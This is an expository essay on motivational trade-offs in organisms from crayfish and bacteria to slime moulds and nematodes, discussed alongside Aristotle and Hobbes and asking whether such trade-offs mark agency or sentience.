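# Trading One Inclination Against Another in Self-Moving Organisms, and Its Use as a Marker of Agency

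## Self-movement, competing inclinations and the question at issue

In a motivational trade-off, an organism gives up more or less of one good, or accepts more or less harm, depending on how much of another good is at stake. Some writers on animal minds treat this behaviour as a sign that an animal acts rather than merely moves. Whether it should count as one depends on how many organisms and machines can make such trade-offs, and on what making them requires.

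Liden and Herberholz let juvenile crayfish forage in an artificial stream and exposed them to moving shadows that imitated an attacking predator. As Herberholz and Marquart recount in *Decision Making and Behavioral Choice during Predator Avoidance* (2012), some animals froze for several seconds and then went back to foraging, while others flipped their tails and shot backwards, away from both the shadow and the food. A crayfish cannot do both at once. Slower shadows mostly produced tail-flips, and faster ones mostly produced freezing. Under the same shadow, well-fed crayfish tail-flip more and freeze less than unfed ones. Freezing keeps the animal near its meal, perhaps at greater risk. The discussion needs more neutral words than "wants" and "fears", because a count of tail-flips cannot establish that a hungry crayfish wants the food more than it fears the shadow.

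### The terms

A self-mover is an organism or machine that starts and steers its own movement from an internal source of energy and control. Coren (2019), in *Aristotle on Animal Self-Motion*, contrasts a torn rag in a creek with a duck. The water carries the rag downhill, while the duck resists the current and then flies to a particular spot, whatever the wind direction. Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), asked why engines that move themselves by springs and wheels, as a watch does, should not count as having an artificial life. A watch has an internal spring but doesn't steer its movement, so it meets only half of the definition.

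An inclination is a state that pushes behaviour towards or away from something. The shadow puts the crayfish in such a state whether or not anything inside the crayfish represents a predator. A desire is an inclination that represents its goal, as when a thirsty person has a glass of water in mind. Whether a given organism has desires in this sense is part of the dispute.

Suppression occurs when one inclination weakens or blocks another, by whatever mechanism. Crayfish have a neural mechanism that could do this. *The giant escape neurons of crayfish*, a review of the large nerve cells that trigger tail-flips, describes a slow, widespread inhibition that descends from the brain and makes one of these cells, the lateral giant, harder to fire. Experimenters traced the inhibition to the brain by showing that it disappeared when they cut the nerve tracts leading down from there. This inhibition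 is "relative", meaning that a strong enough input still triggers the escape. The same cell is also subject to an "absolute" inhibition, which no input overcomes.

Restraint is narrower than suppression: it means withholding a response that something has already prompted, for the sake of a different or later outcome. A crayfish whose escape cell has become harder to fire shows suppression. To call this restraint, an observer would also need evidence that a later outcome, such as the meal still being there when the shadow has gone, helps explain why the animal stays.

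### A worked example

Suppose that an animal compares a food signal F with a danger signal D, and that hunger multiplies the food signal by a weight w. It approaches the food if

wF − D > 0

and otherwise retreats. Let F be 6 and D be 7. With w = 1 for a sated animal the result is −1, and the animal retreats. With w = 2 for a hungry one the result is 5, and it approaches, although the food and the danger are the same as before. Now add a second rule, by which an animal that has begun to feed registers danger at only a fifth of its strength. D falls from 7 to 1.4, the result for the sated animal becomes 4.6, and it stays.

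| State of the animal | wF − D | What it does | Danger at which it gives up the food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sated, not feeding | 6 − 7 = −1 | Retreats | 6 |
| Hungry, not feeding | 12 − 7 = 5 | Approaches | 12 |
| Sated, already feeding | 6 − 1.4 = 4.6 | Stays | 30 |

The last column shows why all three rows still describe a trade-off. Each animal leaves at some level of danger, and that level rises if the food improves. If feeding cut the danger signal to zero, as an absolute inhibition would, the animal would stay however great the danger, and there would be no trade-off.

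A third animal might be sated and not feeding, with a result of −1. The danger prompts it to retreat, but it shows restraint by holding still, because it expects the shadow to pass and the food to remain. From outside, it looks just like the hungry animal and the feeding one, since all three stay at the food while facing a danger of 7. The hungry animal stays because it gives food more weight, the feeding animal because it registers less danger, and the third because it takes account of what it expects to happen.

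Varying the danger and noting when each animal leaves does not fully show whether an animal responds more strongly to food or less strongly to danger. The condition wF > D is equivalent to F > D/w, so an animal whose hunger multiplies the food signal by five would make exactly the same choices as one that registers danger at a fifth of its strength. Telling the two apart requires investigating the mechanism, for example by cutting nerve tracts in the crayfish.

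Real animals shift as the first two rows describe. *To escape or to pursue* reports on crabs that may flee from a moving object or chase it as prey. Over 22 days without food, male crabs chased more, and fled and froze less. Females showed no such change. In a second experiment, lasting 17 days, regularly fed males behaved as before, while unfed males chased more and began to chase sooner. The investigators call this a value-based decision because factors other than the stimulus affect it. By that standard, the formula above makes value-based decisions too, since w is such a factor.

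A formula of this kind may be only a fixed, inherited rule for combining signals, which yields a sensible balance without the organism representing harms or benefits. Behaviour that fits the formula also does not prove that the animal has a common currency, a single internal scale on which it compares unlike goods and harms. The subtraction puts food and danger on one scale, but an animal could behave as if it subtracted because two separate reflexes have opposing effects on the same muscles.

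### Aristotle and Hobbes on conflicting desires

Philosophers disagreed about what such an animal is doing long before neuroscience existed. Aristotle, in *On the Soul*, held that an animal, unless something compels it, moves only when it has an impulse towards or away from an object. He ruled out nutrition as the source of movement because plants take in food and stay where they are, and perception because many animals perceive but never leave their place. Thought alone often produces no movement, as when people know what they ought to do and fail to do it. Appetite does not fully account for movement either, because people who resist temptation have the appetite but do not follow it. He concluded that movement comes from a single faculty of desire, which includes rational wish, and that thought or imagination supplies its object.

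*On the Motion of Animals*, a short treatise by Aristotle, describes the simplest case, in which an animal has one desire for one object and no competing inclination. The animal has an appetite for drink, identifies something as drink through its senses, and drinks at once. Aristotle likens the process to an automatic puppet, in which a tiny movement releases the levers.

In the third book of *On the Soul*, chapter 10, Aristotle writes that appetites run counter to one another when reason and a desire are contrary, and that this can happen only in beings with a sense of time. Reason leads us to hold back because of what is coming, while desire responds to the pleasant thing close at hand, which seems good without qualification to anyone who does not look further ahead. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he writes that "appetite is contrary to choice, but not appetite to appetite", and that children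 and the lower animals act voluntarily but do not choose. Taken strictly, this implies that the crayfish has no conflict of desires.

There are reasons to doubt the strict reading. In the next chapter of *On the Soul*, Aristotle allows that one appetite can overpower another, as one sphere passes its movement to the next, though he is discussing human weakness of will. The sentence from the *Ethics* may mean only that two appetites differ in their objects, whereas a choice and an appetite can oppose each other over the same drink.

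The phrase "a sense of time" also rules out less than it seems to. Bowin, in *Aristotle on the Perception and Cognition of Time*, shows that Aristotle grants memory to some animals without intellect, and that memory on his account involves perceiving that time has passed. Ancient commentators saw the difficulty and gave animals a lesser grasp of time. Themistius thought that they perceive only how something affected them earlier, and the commentator known as Pseudo-Philoponus that they perceive winter or summer but cannot count days and hours. On Bowin's reading, the passage about conflict concerns the future, which a being pictures through a kind of imagination that only calculating creatures have. If he is right, Aristotle was setting a condition for restraint. The passage does not deal with two present inclinations, which is the crayfish's situation, since the food and the shadow are both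 there now.

Aristotle was more demanding about weighing. He wrote that deciding between this and that is already a task for calculation, and that it requires a single standard because one pursues what is greater. This is close to the modern idea of a common currency, and he reserved it for animals that can calculate. Bowin cautions that the standard need not measure only value, since deliberation also involves calculating quantities such as amounts of seed and lengths of time.

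Hobbes set the bar lower in *Of the Interior Beginnings of Voluntary Motions*, the sixth chapter of *Leviathan*, where he traced voluntary movement to small motions inside the body, which he called endeavour. Endeavour towards the thing that causes it is appetite, and endeavour away from something is aversion. Deliberation is the whole series of alternating appetites, aversions, hopes and fears about one thing, which lasts until the creature acts or gives the thing up as impossible. Because this series occurs in other animals no less than in humans, Hobbes concluded that "beasts also deliberate". They also have a will, because the will is the last appetite or aversion before the act. He counted a wish that someone had but did not act on as an inclination and not a will, because the action depends on the last inclination or appetite in the series.

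Aristotle and Hobbes disagree about what a conflict requires. For Aristotle, at least in the passage on time, it requires reason to oppose desire. Hobbes needed only appetites and aversions that follow one another, with no higher faculty to judge between them. He rejected the scholastic definition of will as rational appetite because that definition would make a voluntary act against reason impossible.

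Hobbes, however, held that voluntary motion always depends on a prior thought of where to go, by which way and for what, and that foresight of good and bad consequences raises the appetites and aversions in deliberation. An animal that acts on wF − D needs no such foresight. It also need not alternate between appetite and aversion, since a single calculation gives a single result. It can therefore trade food against danger without deliberating in Hobbes's sense or meeting Aristotle's condition for conflict. Neither philosopher knew of bacteria, and neither clearly addressed organisms that balance two influences without picturing anything.

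### Agency, sentience and two separate questions

Agency is the capacity to act, as opposed to merely undergoing or producing movement. Modern theories differ widely on where it begins. Aristotle distinguished what the whole animal does from what its parts do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's De Motu Animalium* (2025), he regarded a purposeful step, or even deliberately staying put, as something the whole animal does. Digestion, by contrast, involves neither cognition nor desire. A pounding heart involves cognition, as when the animal notices something frightening, but the animal need not want its heart to pound. On this view, a crayfish's freezing could count as an action even though nothing moves.

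Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. The older texts hardly separate it from agency. Aristotle held that even an animal with only the sense of touch feels pleasure and pain, and therefore has desire. Hobbes defined pleasure as the appearance or sense of good, and held that every appetite comes with some delight and every aversion with some displeasure. If either was right, evidence that a creature has desires is also evidence that it feels.

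That inference needs an argument, because something could have one of the two properties without the other, at least in principle. An animal fixed to a rock might feel pain and be able to do nothing about it, and Aristotle mentions animals that perceive but never move from their place. Conversely, a machine might select its movements based on their likely results and feel nothing. Whether this would be enough for agency is contested, but the absence of feeling does not settle the question. A behaviour might therefore be good evidence for one property and poor evidence for the other.

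A marker is an observable feature whose presence is meant to raise the probability of a property that nobody can observe directly. Proposing the motivational trade-off as a marker of agency raises two questions that are easily confused. The first is whether every self-mover can hold back one inclination in favour of another, or only some can. There is a general argument that anything with several needs and one body must have this capacity, and its conclusion can be checked against observations of particular organisms. The second question is what the capacity shows when an organism or machine has it. More observations of the same kind will not answer this, because three animals can stay at the same food under three different rules, and someone has to decide which of the rules, if any, amounts to acting.

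Whether all self-movers make trade-offs affects whether trade-offs can mark agency. If they all do, we learn nothing from seeing a trade-off beyond the fact that the organism moves itself, so we can't use it to distinguish agents from other self-movers. If only some do, trade-offs divide self-movers into two groups, but the division could reflect something other than agency, such as how many needs an organism has or how its nerves happen to connect.

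## Bacteria, white blood cells and slime moulds: conflict without neurons

If every self-mover can make motivational trade-offs, single-celled ones can too. They have no nerves through which one signal could inhibit another, as happens in the crayfish, so any balancing must happen in their chemistry. Biologists understand this chemistry best in the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which moves towards some chemicals and away from others, a behaviour called chemotaxis. According to the University of Utah's *An overview of E. coli chemotaxis*, the cells swim towards amino acids, sugars and oxygen, and away from potentially noxious chemicals such as alcohols and fatty acids.

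### How E. coli steers

*E. coli* has four to six helical flagella, each driven by a rotary motor in the cell wall. When the motors turn counter-clockwise, the cell swims fairly straight for about a second, which biologists call a run. When they turn clockwise, it tumbles for about a tenth of a second and sets off in a random new direction. The cell therefore cannot aim at anything. It can only prolong the runs that happen to take it somewhere better. Park and Aminzare (2021), in *A Mathematical Description of Bacterial Chemotaxis in Response to Two Stimuli*, describe how a chemical outside the cell affects the motors:

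1. Receptors in the cell membrane sit in clusters, which a linking protein connects to an enzyme called CheA.
2. When the surroundings are uniform, CheA attaches a phosphate group to itself and passes it on to a small protein, CheY.
3. CheY with its phosphate binds to the motor and makes a switch to clockwise rotation, and so a tumble, more likely. Another protein, CheZ, soon strips the phosphate off again.
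4. When an attractant binds to a receptor, CheA becomes less active. Less CheY then carries phosphate, and the run lasts longer.

A slower process resets the system. An enzyme called CheR adds methyl groups to the receptors, which makes CheA more active. Another enzyme, CheB, removes them, but only when it has received phosphate from CheA. When an attractant reduces CheA's activity, less CheB is active, so methyl groups build up and CheA returns to its earlier activity even though the attractant is still there. A steady concentration, however high, therefore soon stops affecting the cell's swimming.

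This adaptation gives the cell a short-term memory. The methyl groups reflect the concentration a moment ago, and the binding at the receptors reflects the concentration now. *Dynamic response phenotypes and model discrimination in systems and synthetic biology* (2025) points out that bacteria sense changes over time rather than differences in space. If the attractant concentration rises as the cell swims, the current run is heading in the right direction.

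### Two attractants in opposite directions

Kalinin, Neumann and colleagues (2010), in *Responses of Escherichia coli Bacteria to Two Opposing Chemoattractant Gradients*, exposed cells in a microfluidic device to opposing gradients of two equally potent attractants, serine and methyl-aspartate, so that a cell moving toward more of one moved toward less of the other. *E. coli* detects serine with the receptor Tsr and methyl-aspartate with the receptor Tar, the two most abundant of its five main receptor types. The direction the cells took depended on their ratio of Tar to Tsr, which varied with the density of the culture in which they had grown but not with how long they had been growing.

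Park and Aminzare modelled this set-up. In shallow gradients, the direction in which the cells drift depends on the sign of

V = r₁ (S₁′/S₁) + r₂ (S₂′/S₂)

Here S₁ is the concentration of methyl-aspartate at the cell's position and S₁′ is its slope, so S₁′/S₁ is the proportional change per micrometre. S₂ and S₂′ are the same quantities for serine. The weights r₁ and r₂ are the shares of Tar and Tsr among the receptors, which add up to 1. The cells drift towards methyl-aspartate if V is positive and towards serine if it is negative.

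In one of their examples, the concentration of methyl-aspartate rises steadily from 130 to 330 units along a 400-micrometre channel, while that of serine falls from 20 to 8. The table gives the ratio of Tar to Tsr, calculated from their formula, at which the two pulls cancel at each of three positions.

| Position in the channel | Change in methyl-aspartate per micrometre | Change in serine per micrometre | Tar/Tsr ratio at which the pulls cancel |
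|---|---|---|---|
| Serine end | +0.38% | −0.15% | 0.39 |
| Middle | +0.22% | −0.21% | 0.99 |
| Methyl-aspartate end | +0.15% | −0.38% | 2.48 |

Park and Aminzare simulated 100,000 cells that started in the middle and swam for 200 seconds. Cells with a ratio of 1.5 moved towards methyl-aspartate, and those with a ratio of 0.5 moved towards serine. The results agree qualitatively with the experiment, but the threshold comes from the model, and Kalinin and colleagues did not measure it.

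The last column of the table also implies that the cells should stop short of the ends. As a cell approaches the methyl-aspartate end, methyl-aspartate keeps rising at the same slope, but each step is a smaller proportional increase, while the proportional drop in serine gets larger. For a ratio of 1.5, the formula puts the balance point at about 296 micrometres, roughly three quarters of the way along. The simulated cells therefore give up some of each attractant for the other, at a rate that changes with their position.

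This sum has the same form as the rule wF − D from the crayfish example, but its weights correspond to physical quantities, the numbers of two kinds of receptor. Those numbers depend on the conditions in which the cell grew, so the cell's state reweights the signals. However, neither signal suppresses the other in the formula, because the methyl-aspartate term is just as large with serine present as without it, and the two terms only offset each other. Both signals also act on the same enzyme, so the motors respond to a single level of CheY, and there is no second inclination left to suppress. Real receptors may interact more than this, because the model leaves out crosstalk between neighbouring receptors of different types.

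The behaviour fits the definition of a motivational trade-off if we count steepness as the measure of what is at stake. The amount of an attractant matters much less. Within the model's range of concentrations, doubling the serine everywhere leaves S₂′/S₂ and the cell's course unchanged. This makes the sum a good candidate for a fixed rule. *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* (Desmond, 2023) nevertheless uses bacterial chemotaxis to illustrate deliberation.

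### When opposing signals serve one need

Opposing responses inside a bacterium can serve a single need. *E. coli* avoids both strong acid and strong alkali. *Opposite responses by different chemoreceptors set a tunable preference point* reports that the cells switch from seeking alkali to seeking acid at a well-defined pH, because the chemoreceptors Tar and Tsr respond to pH in opposite ways. Together, the two responses keep the cell near a tolerable pH without it giving up another good, much as heating and cooling keep a room at one temperature.

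The two receptors can also respond differently to a single substance. *Chemotaxis of Escherichia coli to major hormones and polyamines* reports tests of hormones found in the human gut on strains engineered to have only one of the two receptors. Norepinephrine attracted the cells through Tar and repelled them through Tsr, and the behaviour of ordinary cells resulted from the interplay of both. According to *A sensitive versatile microfluidic assay for bacterial chemotaxis*, Tar senses the amino acid leucine as an attractant at low concentrations, and Tsr senses it as a repellent at higher ones.

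The cell's recent history can change these responses too. *Mechanism of bidirectional thermotaxis in Escherichia coli* explains how the receptors Tar and Tsr, and the methyl groups on them, lead the bacteria to gather at a preferred temperature. In a plain buffer, both receptors steer the cells towards warmth. This response weakens as the temperature rises, because the receptors gain methyl groups. Chemical attractants also change the number of methyl groups, so a cell's response to heat depends partly on which chemicals it has encountered.

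Repulsion may help a bacterium reach food. AZoLifeSciences' *How Microbes Use Opposing Signals To Catch Moving Nutrients* (2026) reports on simulations by Bloxham, Lee and Gore in which a particle releases chemicals as it sinks through water. The gradient lags behind the particle, so a bacterium that only follows an attractant often misses the particle. If the bacterium is also repelled by a second chemical that spreads more slowly, it turns towards the forward part of the particle's path. For a particle with a radius of 10 micrometres, sinking at 9 micrometres per second, repulsion made interception 2.8 times as likely, although the bacteria swam at no more than 6 micrometres per second. The average gain over a wider range of conditions was 117%, but in some conditions repulsion made interception less likely.

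Existing data on *E. coli* fit this pattern, because amino acids that spread fast tend to attract it and slower ones tend to repel it. Experimenters still have to test the strategy by tracking real cells in such gradients. If cells do use it, an observer who sees a bacterium avoid a nutrient might conclude that it is giving up food for safety, when it is avoiding the nutrient as part of how it catches the food.

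*Life in a tight spot* (2026), a review of bacterial life in soil, describes a case that looks more like restraint, in which bacteria leave an immediate reward for a better one. *E. coli* has a choice between a strong attractant that is a poor nutrient and a weak attractant that is a rich one. The cells first gather at the strong attractant. As they consume it, they create a gradient that points the other way, and once they are dense enough, a band of them leaves for the richer food. No cell needs to anticipate the better meal, because its receptors respond throughout to the concentrations around it, which the bacteria have changed by eating. Their initial choice of the poorer food also shows that how strongly a chemical attracts bacteria can differ from its value as food.

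### Neutrophils: one signal overrides another

Neutrophils, the most abundant white blood cells in the bloodstream, reach an infection by leaving the blood vessels and crawling through tissue. Different chemicals guide them on different parts of the route. Intermediary signals, such as interleukin-8 and leukotriene B4, draw them out of the vessels and into the general area. The body's own cells, including those that line the blood vessels, release these signals. End-target signals mark the infection itself. They include fMLP, a small molecule from bacteria, and C5a, a fragment of an immune-system protein. Near an infection, a neutrophil may meet both kinds of signal at once, coming from different directions.

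In *An intracellular signaling hierarchy determines direction of migration in opposing chemotactic gradients* (2002), Heit, Tavener and colleagues let neutrophils crawl under agarose gel between competing gradients. The cells preferentially moved towards the end-target signal, even when its concentration was a thousandth of the intermediary signal's.

Heit and colleagues explain this by two pathways inside the cell. End-target signals work mainly through the enzyme p38, and intermediary signals through the enzymes PI3K and Akt. When both signals were present, Akt was much less active. The bacterial toxin LPS, which activates p38, also inhibited Akt and stopped the cells from moving towards intermediary signals. An end-target signal can therefore block the response to intermediary signals without drawing the cell in another direction.

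In the most telling experiment, Heit and colleagues blocked p38 with drugs. The order of priority reversed, and the cells moved preferentially towards the intermediary signals. Those signals could even draw them out of an area that contained an end-target signal, and this response was two to five times as strong as expected. It was accompanied by stronger and longer-lasting Akt activity. This is clear evidence of suppression, because blocking one pathway released the other.

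It is less clear whether the neutrophil also makes a trade-off. It follows an end-target signal even at a thousandth of the intermediary signal's concentration. It might do so however strong the intermediary signal is, which would mean there is no trade-off. Or it might give the end-target signal more than a thousand times the weight, in which case it would still follow a strong enough intermediary signal.

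*Neutrophil diversity and function in health and disease*, a review from December 2024, describes neutrophils as ignoring intermediary signals once they meet end-target ones, which suggests an absolute ranking. *Oscillatory Behavior of Neutrophils under Opposing Chemoattractant Gradients Supports a Winner-Take-All Mechanism* reports that cells went back and forth between two sources, and takes this as evidence that one signal at a time controls their direction. If the cells simply summed the signals, they would tend to stay near the point where the two pulls balance, as in the model of *E. coli*. Even so, *Convergent and Divergent Migratory Patterns of Human Neutrophils inside Microfluidic Mazes* says that how neutrophils combine several signals is not fully understood.

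The ranking also depends on the cell's state. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2016), in *Endotoxin promotes neutrophil hierarchical chemotaxis via the p38-membrane receptor pathway*, found that LPS made neutrophils favour fMLP more strongly over the other signals. LPS increased the number of fMLP receptors on the cell surface and reduced the number of receptors for interleukin-8 and leukotriene B4. Neutrophils thus combine suppression inside the cell with a change in receptor numbers like the one in *E. coli*.

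### Why it matters that a neutrophil is not an organism

A neutrophil starts and steers its own movement, but it is part of an organism, so it falls outside the definition of a self-mover. It is therefore not evidence for or against the claim that every self-moving organism can trade one inclination against another. It does show that a cell can suppress one response in favour of another without neurons.

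The neutrophil also gives reason to doubt that suppression indicates agency. Militello (2019), in *Motility Control of Symbionts and Organelles by the Eukaryotic Cell*, adopts three criteria for an agent. It must have a clear boundary between inside and outside, be the source of its activity, and act according to its own norms or goals. A neutrophil has a membrane and moves under its own power, so it plausibly meets the first two. Whether it meets the third is less clear, because the order of priority among its signals serves the defence of the whole body. Both kinds of signal normally lead the cell along a single route to the infection, and when they point in different directions, it is difficult to name two needs of the neutrophil that conflict.

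Militello's own examples show that the parts of a living system can move, or stop moving, in ways that serve the whole. In a biofilm, a community of bacteria attached to a surface, the bacteria swim to the surface and then lose their motility as they build a shared matrix around themselves. *Mixotricha paradoxa*, a single-celled organism from the gut of termites, relies on bacteria living on its surface to move. It has four flagella of its own, but it cannot move when antibiotics remove or inhibit the bacteria. Militello concludes that being part of a larger whole restricts the parts' agency without necessarily abolishing it. Someone who accepts suppression as sufficient for agency would have to go much further and count every neutrophil in a human body as an agent.

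### Physarum: better food in harmful light

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a whole organism made of a single cell. *Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists* describes it as a cell with many nuclei, visible to the naked eye, that grows as a network of contracting tubes. The tubes pump fluid rhythmically back and forth. The organism crawls through forests in search of food and dark, damp places. *Slime moulds use heuristics* notes that light harms it by slowing its growth and making its nuclei degenerate.

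Latty and Beekman (2010), in *Food quality and the risk of light exposure affect patch‐choice decisions*, gave starved and well-fed slime moulds a choice between two patches of food. When both patches were in the shade, 100% chose the richer one, however small the difference in quality and whether or not they were starved. Latty and Beekman then exposed only the richer patch to light. The slime moulds still chose it when the difference in quality was large, but chose the poorer, shaded patch when the difference was small.

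This result rules out a strict ranking of the kind that neutrophils may have. Some slime moulds entered the lit patch, so avoiding light did not always come first, and some settled for the poorer food, so richer food did not always come first either. Their choice depended on the amount of food at stake, as the definition of a motivational trade-off requires. The experiment is less informative about whether starvation gives food more weight against light. The choice between two shaded patches cannot show this, because it involved no light and every slime mould already chose the richer food.

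National Geographic's *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans* describes another experiment by Latty and Beekman, in which slime moulds had no preference between food with 3% oatmeal in the dark and food with 5% oatmeal in bright light. The two extra percentage points of oatmeal thus roughly offset the light, at least at that brightness. This doesn't establish an exchange rate in a common currency, because an organism can be indifferent between two options without giving each a value of its own. Latty and Beekman observe that animals, including humans, often make choices that suggest they value options only in comparison with one another.

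Experiments on the organism's tubes suggest how such a balance could arise without any central comparison. Nakagaki, Iima and colleagues (2007) placed two food sources near a slime mould. In the dark, it connected them with a thick tube along the shortest route. When they lit part of the area, the tube took a different route. *The role of noise in self-organized decision making* describes the result as balancing the risk from light against the length of the path, and represents light in a mathematical model as making tubes thin faster. The slime mould also widens tubes that carry nutrients and prunes parts of its network that have found none. A longer tube in the dark can therefore outlast a shorter one in the light.

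In this account, food and light both affect the thickness of the same tubes, so their influences combine much as the two attractants do in *E. coli*, and neither has to suppress the other. The account covers only the choice of routes. The choices between patches fit a sum of the two influences equally well, but they would also fit a mechanism in which light weakens the response to food.

*Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of research on *Physarum*, defines decision-making as selecting one of several options on the basis of features the chooser can perceive. The definition deliberately assumes nothing about the mechanism, and *Physarum* meets it easily. The review also says that simple movement towards or away from a stimulus can account for most of its choices between options that differ in a single feature. One exception is the choice between a short and a long route, which depends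 on the ratio of the two lengths and stays the same when the whole arena is scaled up or down.

When *Physarum* finds several foods, it sometimes moves to one and sometimes spreads over many, as National Geographic reports. The general argument that an organism with several needs and one body must hold something back assumes that the body can go to only one place at a time. This is true of a crayfish, but a slime mould can partly escape the constraint. Any part of it that grows into the light still suffers the damage.

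## The nematode that crosses a harmful barrier to reach food

The nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans* must either cross a barrier or stay where it is, whereas a slime mould can spread over two places at once. It is about a millimetre long, lives in rotting matter and eats bacteria. The hermaphrodite has 302 neurons, and biologists have mapped the connections between them, so experimenters can follow a trade-off from sensory cells to movement. Critics who reject trade-offs as evidence of pain use the worm as a counterexample, because they doubt that such a small nervous system feels anything.

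### Copper strips and fructose rings

Ishihara and colleagues devised the basic test in 2002. Sasakura, Tsukada and colleagues (2013) describe its layout in *Japanese studies on neural circuits and behavior of Caenorhabditis elegans*. Worms start on one side of a plate, with a drop of diacetyl, an odour that signals food, on the other side and a strip of toxic copper across the middle. Whether a worm crosses the strip or turns back depends on the relative concentrations of diacetyl and copper.

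In *Intestine-to-neuronal signaling alters risk-taking behaviors in food-deprived Caenorhabditis elegans*, Matty, Lau and colleagues (2022) used this test to measure the effect of hunger. About 20% of well-fed worms crossed a barrier of copper sulphate at 50 millimoles per litre. Worms deprived of food for two hours crossed more often, and the effect was strongest at three hours. It was reversed after three hours back on food. The worms' fat stores had not changed after three hours without food, so the shift happens before they draw noticeably on their reserves.

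In *Neural architecture of hunger-dependent multisensory decision making in C. elegans*, Ghosh, Sanders and colleagues (2016) replaced the copper with fructose, which at high concentrations can kill a worm by drying it out. They placed ten worms at a time inside a fructose ring one centimetre across, with two drops of diacetyl outside it, and counted how many had left after 15 minutes. Concentrations are in moles per litre (M).

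| Fructose in the ring | Diacetyl outside | Time without food | Worms that left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 M | No | None | About 30% |
| 2 M | Yes | None | About 80% |
| 3 M | Yes | None | Almost none |
| 3 M | Yes | 15 minutes | Almost none |
| 3 M | Yes | 1 hour | About 50% |
| 3 M | Yes | 5 hours | More than after 1 hour |

Some worms leave even when there is no odour, because worms tend to disperse. Diacetyl had no effect on mutants that lack its receptor, and weaker diacetyl drew out fewer normal worms. Therefore, neither the food signal nor the danger has absolute priority, and the behaviour meets the definition of a motivational trade-off.

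These percentages, however, are for groups of worms. If half the worms leave, each may have had an even chance of leaving, or half may tolerate more fructose than the rest. Ghosh and colleagues favour the first explanation because the activity of a key neuron in the circuit fluctuates at random.

The two laboratories got different results with fructose. In the tests by Matty and colleagues, hunger did not make worms cross barriers of fructose, salt or quinine, except at one intermediate concentration of fructose. These tests used a different layout and diluted the diacetyl to 1 part in 2,000, compared with 1 in 350 in the ring experiment, so the odour may have been too weak to draw the worms across.

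The balance also varies with the worm's strain and health. *On collective behavior in C. elegans* reports that wild strains cross a stripe of repellent odour that the standard laboratory strain generally does not. A gut infection can cancel the effect of hunger, according to *Intestinal pathogens override hunger-driven decision-making via immune regulation of central serotonin signaling*. The attractant doesn't have to be useful to the worm. *Neuropeptidergic regulation of compulsive ethanol seeking in C. elegans* describes a test in which worms that had spent four hours on ethanol crossed a copper barrier to reach more ethanol.

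### How hunger weakens the danger signal

Ghosh and colleagues traced the fructose decision through a small circuit, in which each three-letter name stands for a pair of neurons:

1. AWA detects diacetyl. ASH detects high concentrations of dissolved substances, and also copper.
2. Both act on RIM through other neurons. Signals from AWA inhibit RIM, and signals from ASH excite it.
3. RIM inhibits the neurons that drive the worm forwards and excites those that drive it backwards. ASH also excites the backward neurons directly.
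4. RIM releases a chemical called tyramine, which makes ASH more sensitive to the barrier. ASH then excites RIM more strongly, and this closes a loop.

Ghosh and colleagues expected RIM to set the balance through the third step, but worms behaved normally without the tyramine receptor through which RIM inhibits the forward neurons. Worms lacking another tyramine receptor, TYRA-2, readily crossed a 3 M ring, and restoring TYRA-2 in ASH alone was enough to keep them inside again. RIM has no synapse onto ASH, so the tyramine must reach it by spreading between cells.

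An hour without food weakens this loop by inhibiting RIM. When the experimenters silenced RIM in fed worms, about half left the 3 M ring, as many as after an hour without food. Silencing it in worms that had gone an hour without food had no further effect. Adding tyramine to the plate made those hungry worms behave like fed ones. After five hours without food, even worms lacking TYRA-2 crossed more often, so longer hunger must also act by another route. Matty and colleagues found one that starts in the gut, where a lack of food moves two gene-regulating proteins within the intestinal cells. The intestine then probably signals to the neurons with an insulin-like molecule.

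As the crayfish example showed, choices alone cannot reveal whether hunger increases the attraction to food or reduces the response to danger. These experiments show that the first hour of hunger mainly reduces the worm's response to danger. The copper results are consistent with this, since hungry worms crossed more often even without diacetyl, while their attraction to diacetyl alone hardly changed. Ghosh and colleagues did find a stronger attraction to diacetyl in hungry worms, but they think this more likely reflects RIM's effect on movement than a greater sensitivity to the odour.

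The food odour can also suppress the response to danger. In *GABAergic motor neurons bias locomotor decision-making in C. elegans*, the experimenters puffed glycerol, another drying agent, near the worm's nose and recorded from AVA, a neuron that drives backward movement. The glycerol excited AVA, but much less when diacetyl was present. Diacetyl no longer had this effect when they reduced a receptor in AVA for the inhibitory transmitter GABA. For the copper test, Sasakura and colleagues describe a model in which the two signals weaken each other. In it, ASH inhibits an interneuron called AIA, AWA excites AIA, and AIA weakens the copper signal. The two attractants in the *E. coli* model, by contrast, only offset each other.

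In the ring experiment, the fructose concentration that the worms met is enough to explain when they left, without any expectation that it would fall. Worms without TYRA-2 stayed inside for about five minutes before the first ones left, while the fructose spread through the agar and the barrier weakened. This delay could look like restraint, as if the worms were waiting for a safer moment. But when the experimenters let the ring spread for five extra minutes before putting the worms in, worms began to leave at once.

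The evidence for a common currency is mixed. *Reliability of an interneuron response depends on an integrated sensory state* proposes that AIA signals the overall positive value of what several sense cells detect, which would be something like a single scale. Other findings suggest separate mechanisms for separate conflicts. Zalucki, Brown and Key (2023), in *What if worms were sentient?*, review how worms respond to octanol, a repellent odour. Hungry worms take longer than fed ones to stop moving towards it. Serotonin makes ASH more sensitive in fed worms, and tyramine counteracts serotonin. Tyramine thus reduces the response of ASH to octanol, although it increases the response of ASH to fructose.

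Worms may also leave a patch of bacteria when it comes with a repellent odour. *Molecular and cellular modulators for multisensory integration in C. elegans* reports that silencing RIM and a neighbouring pair of neurons did not change this behaviour, possibly because the conflict between food and odour had already suppressed them. These differences would be simpler to explain if worms inherited several rules, each suited to one kind of conflict, than if they weighed all goods and harms on one scale.

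### Does the worm invalidate the test for pain?

In 2020 the philosopher Elizabeth Irvine used the worm to challenge trade-offs as a marker of pain. She presumes that *C. elegans* is not conscious. Because the worm still makes motivational trade-offs, she argues, an animal can make them without experiencing anything, so they are not a valid marker of pain. If she is right, seeing a crab make a trade-off does not help to show that the crab feels pain. She draws the same conclusion about associative learning and about nociceptors, the sense cells that respond to harmful stimuli, because the worm has both.

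The conclusion is too strong if a marker only has to raise the probability that a creature feels. One creature that passes the test without feeling anything shows that passing doesn't prove feeling. The test would be worthless only if trade-offs were as common among creatures that feel nothing as among those that feel.

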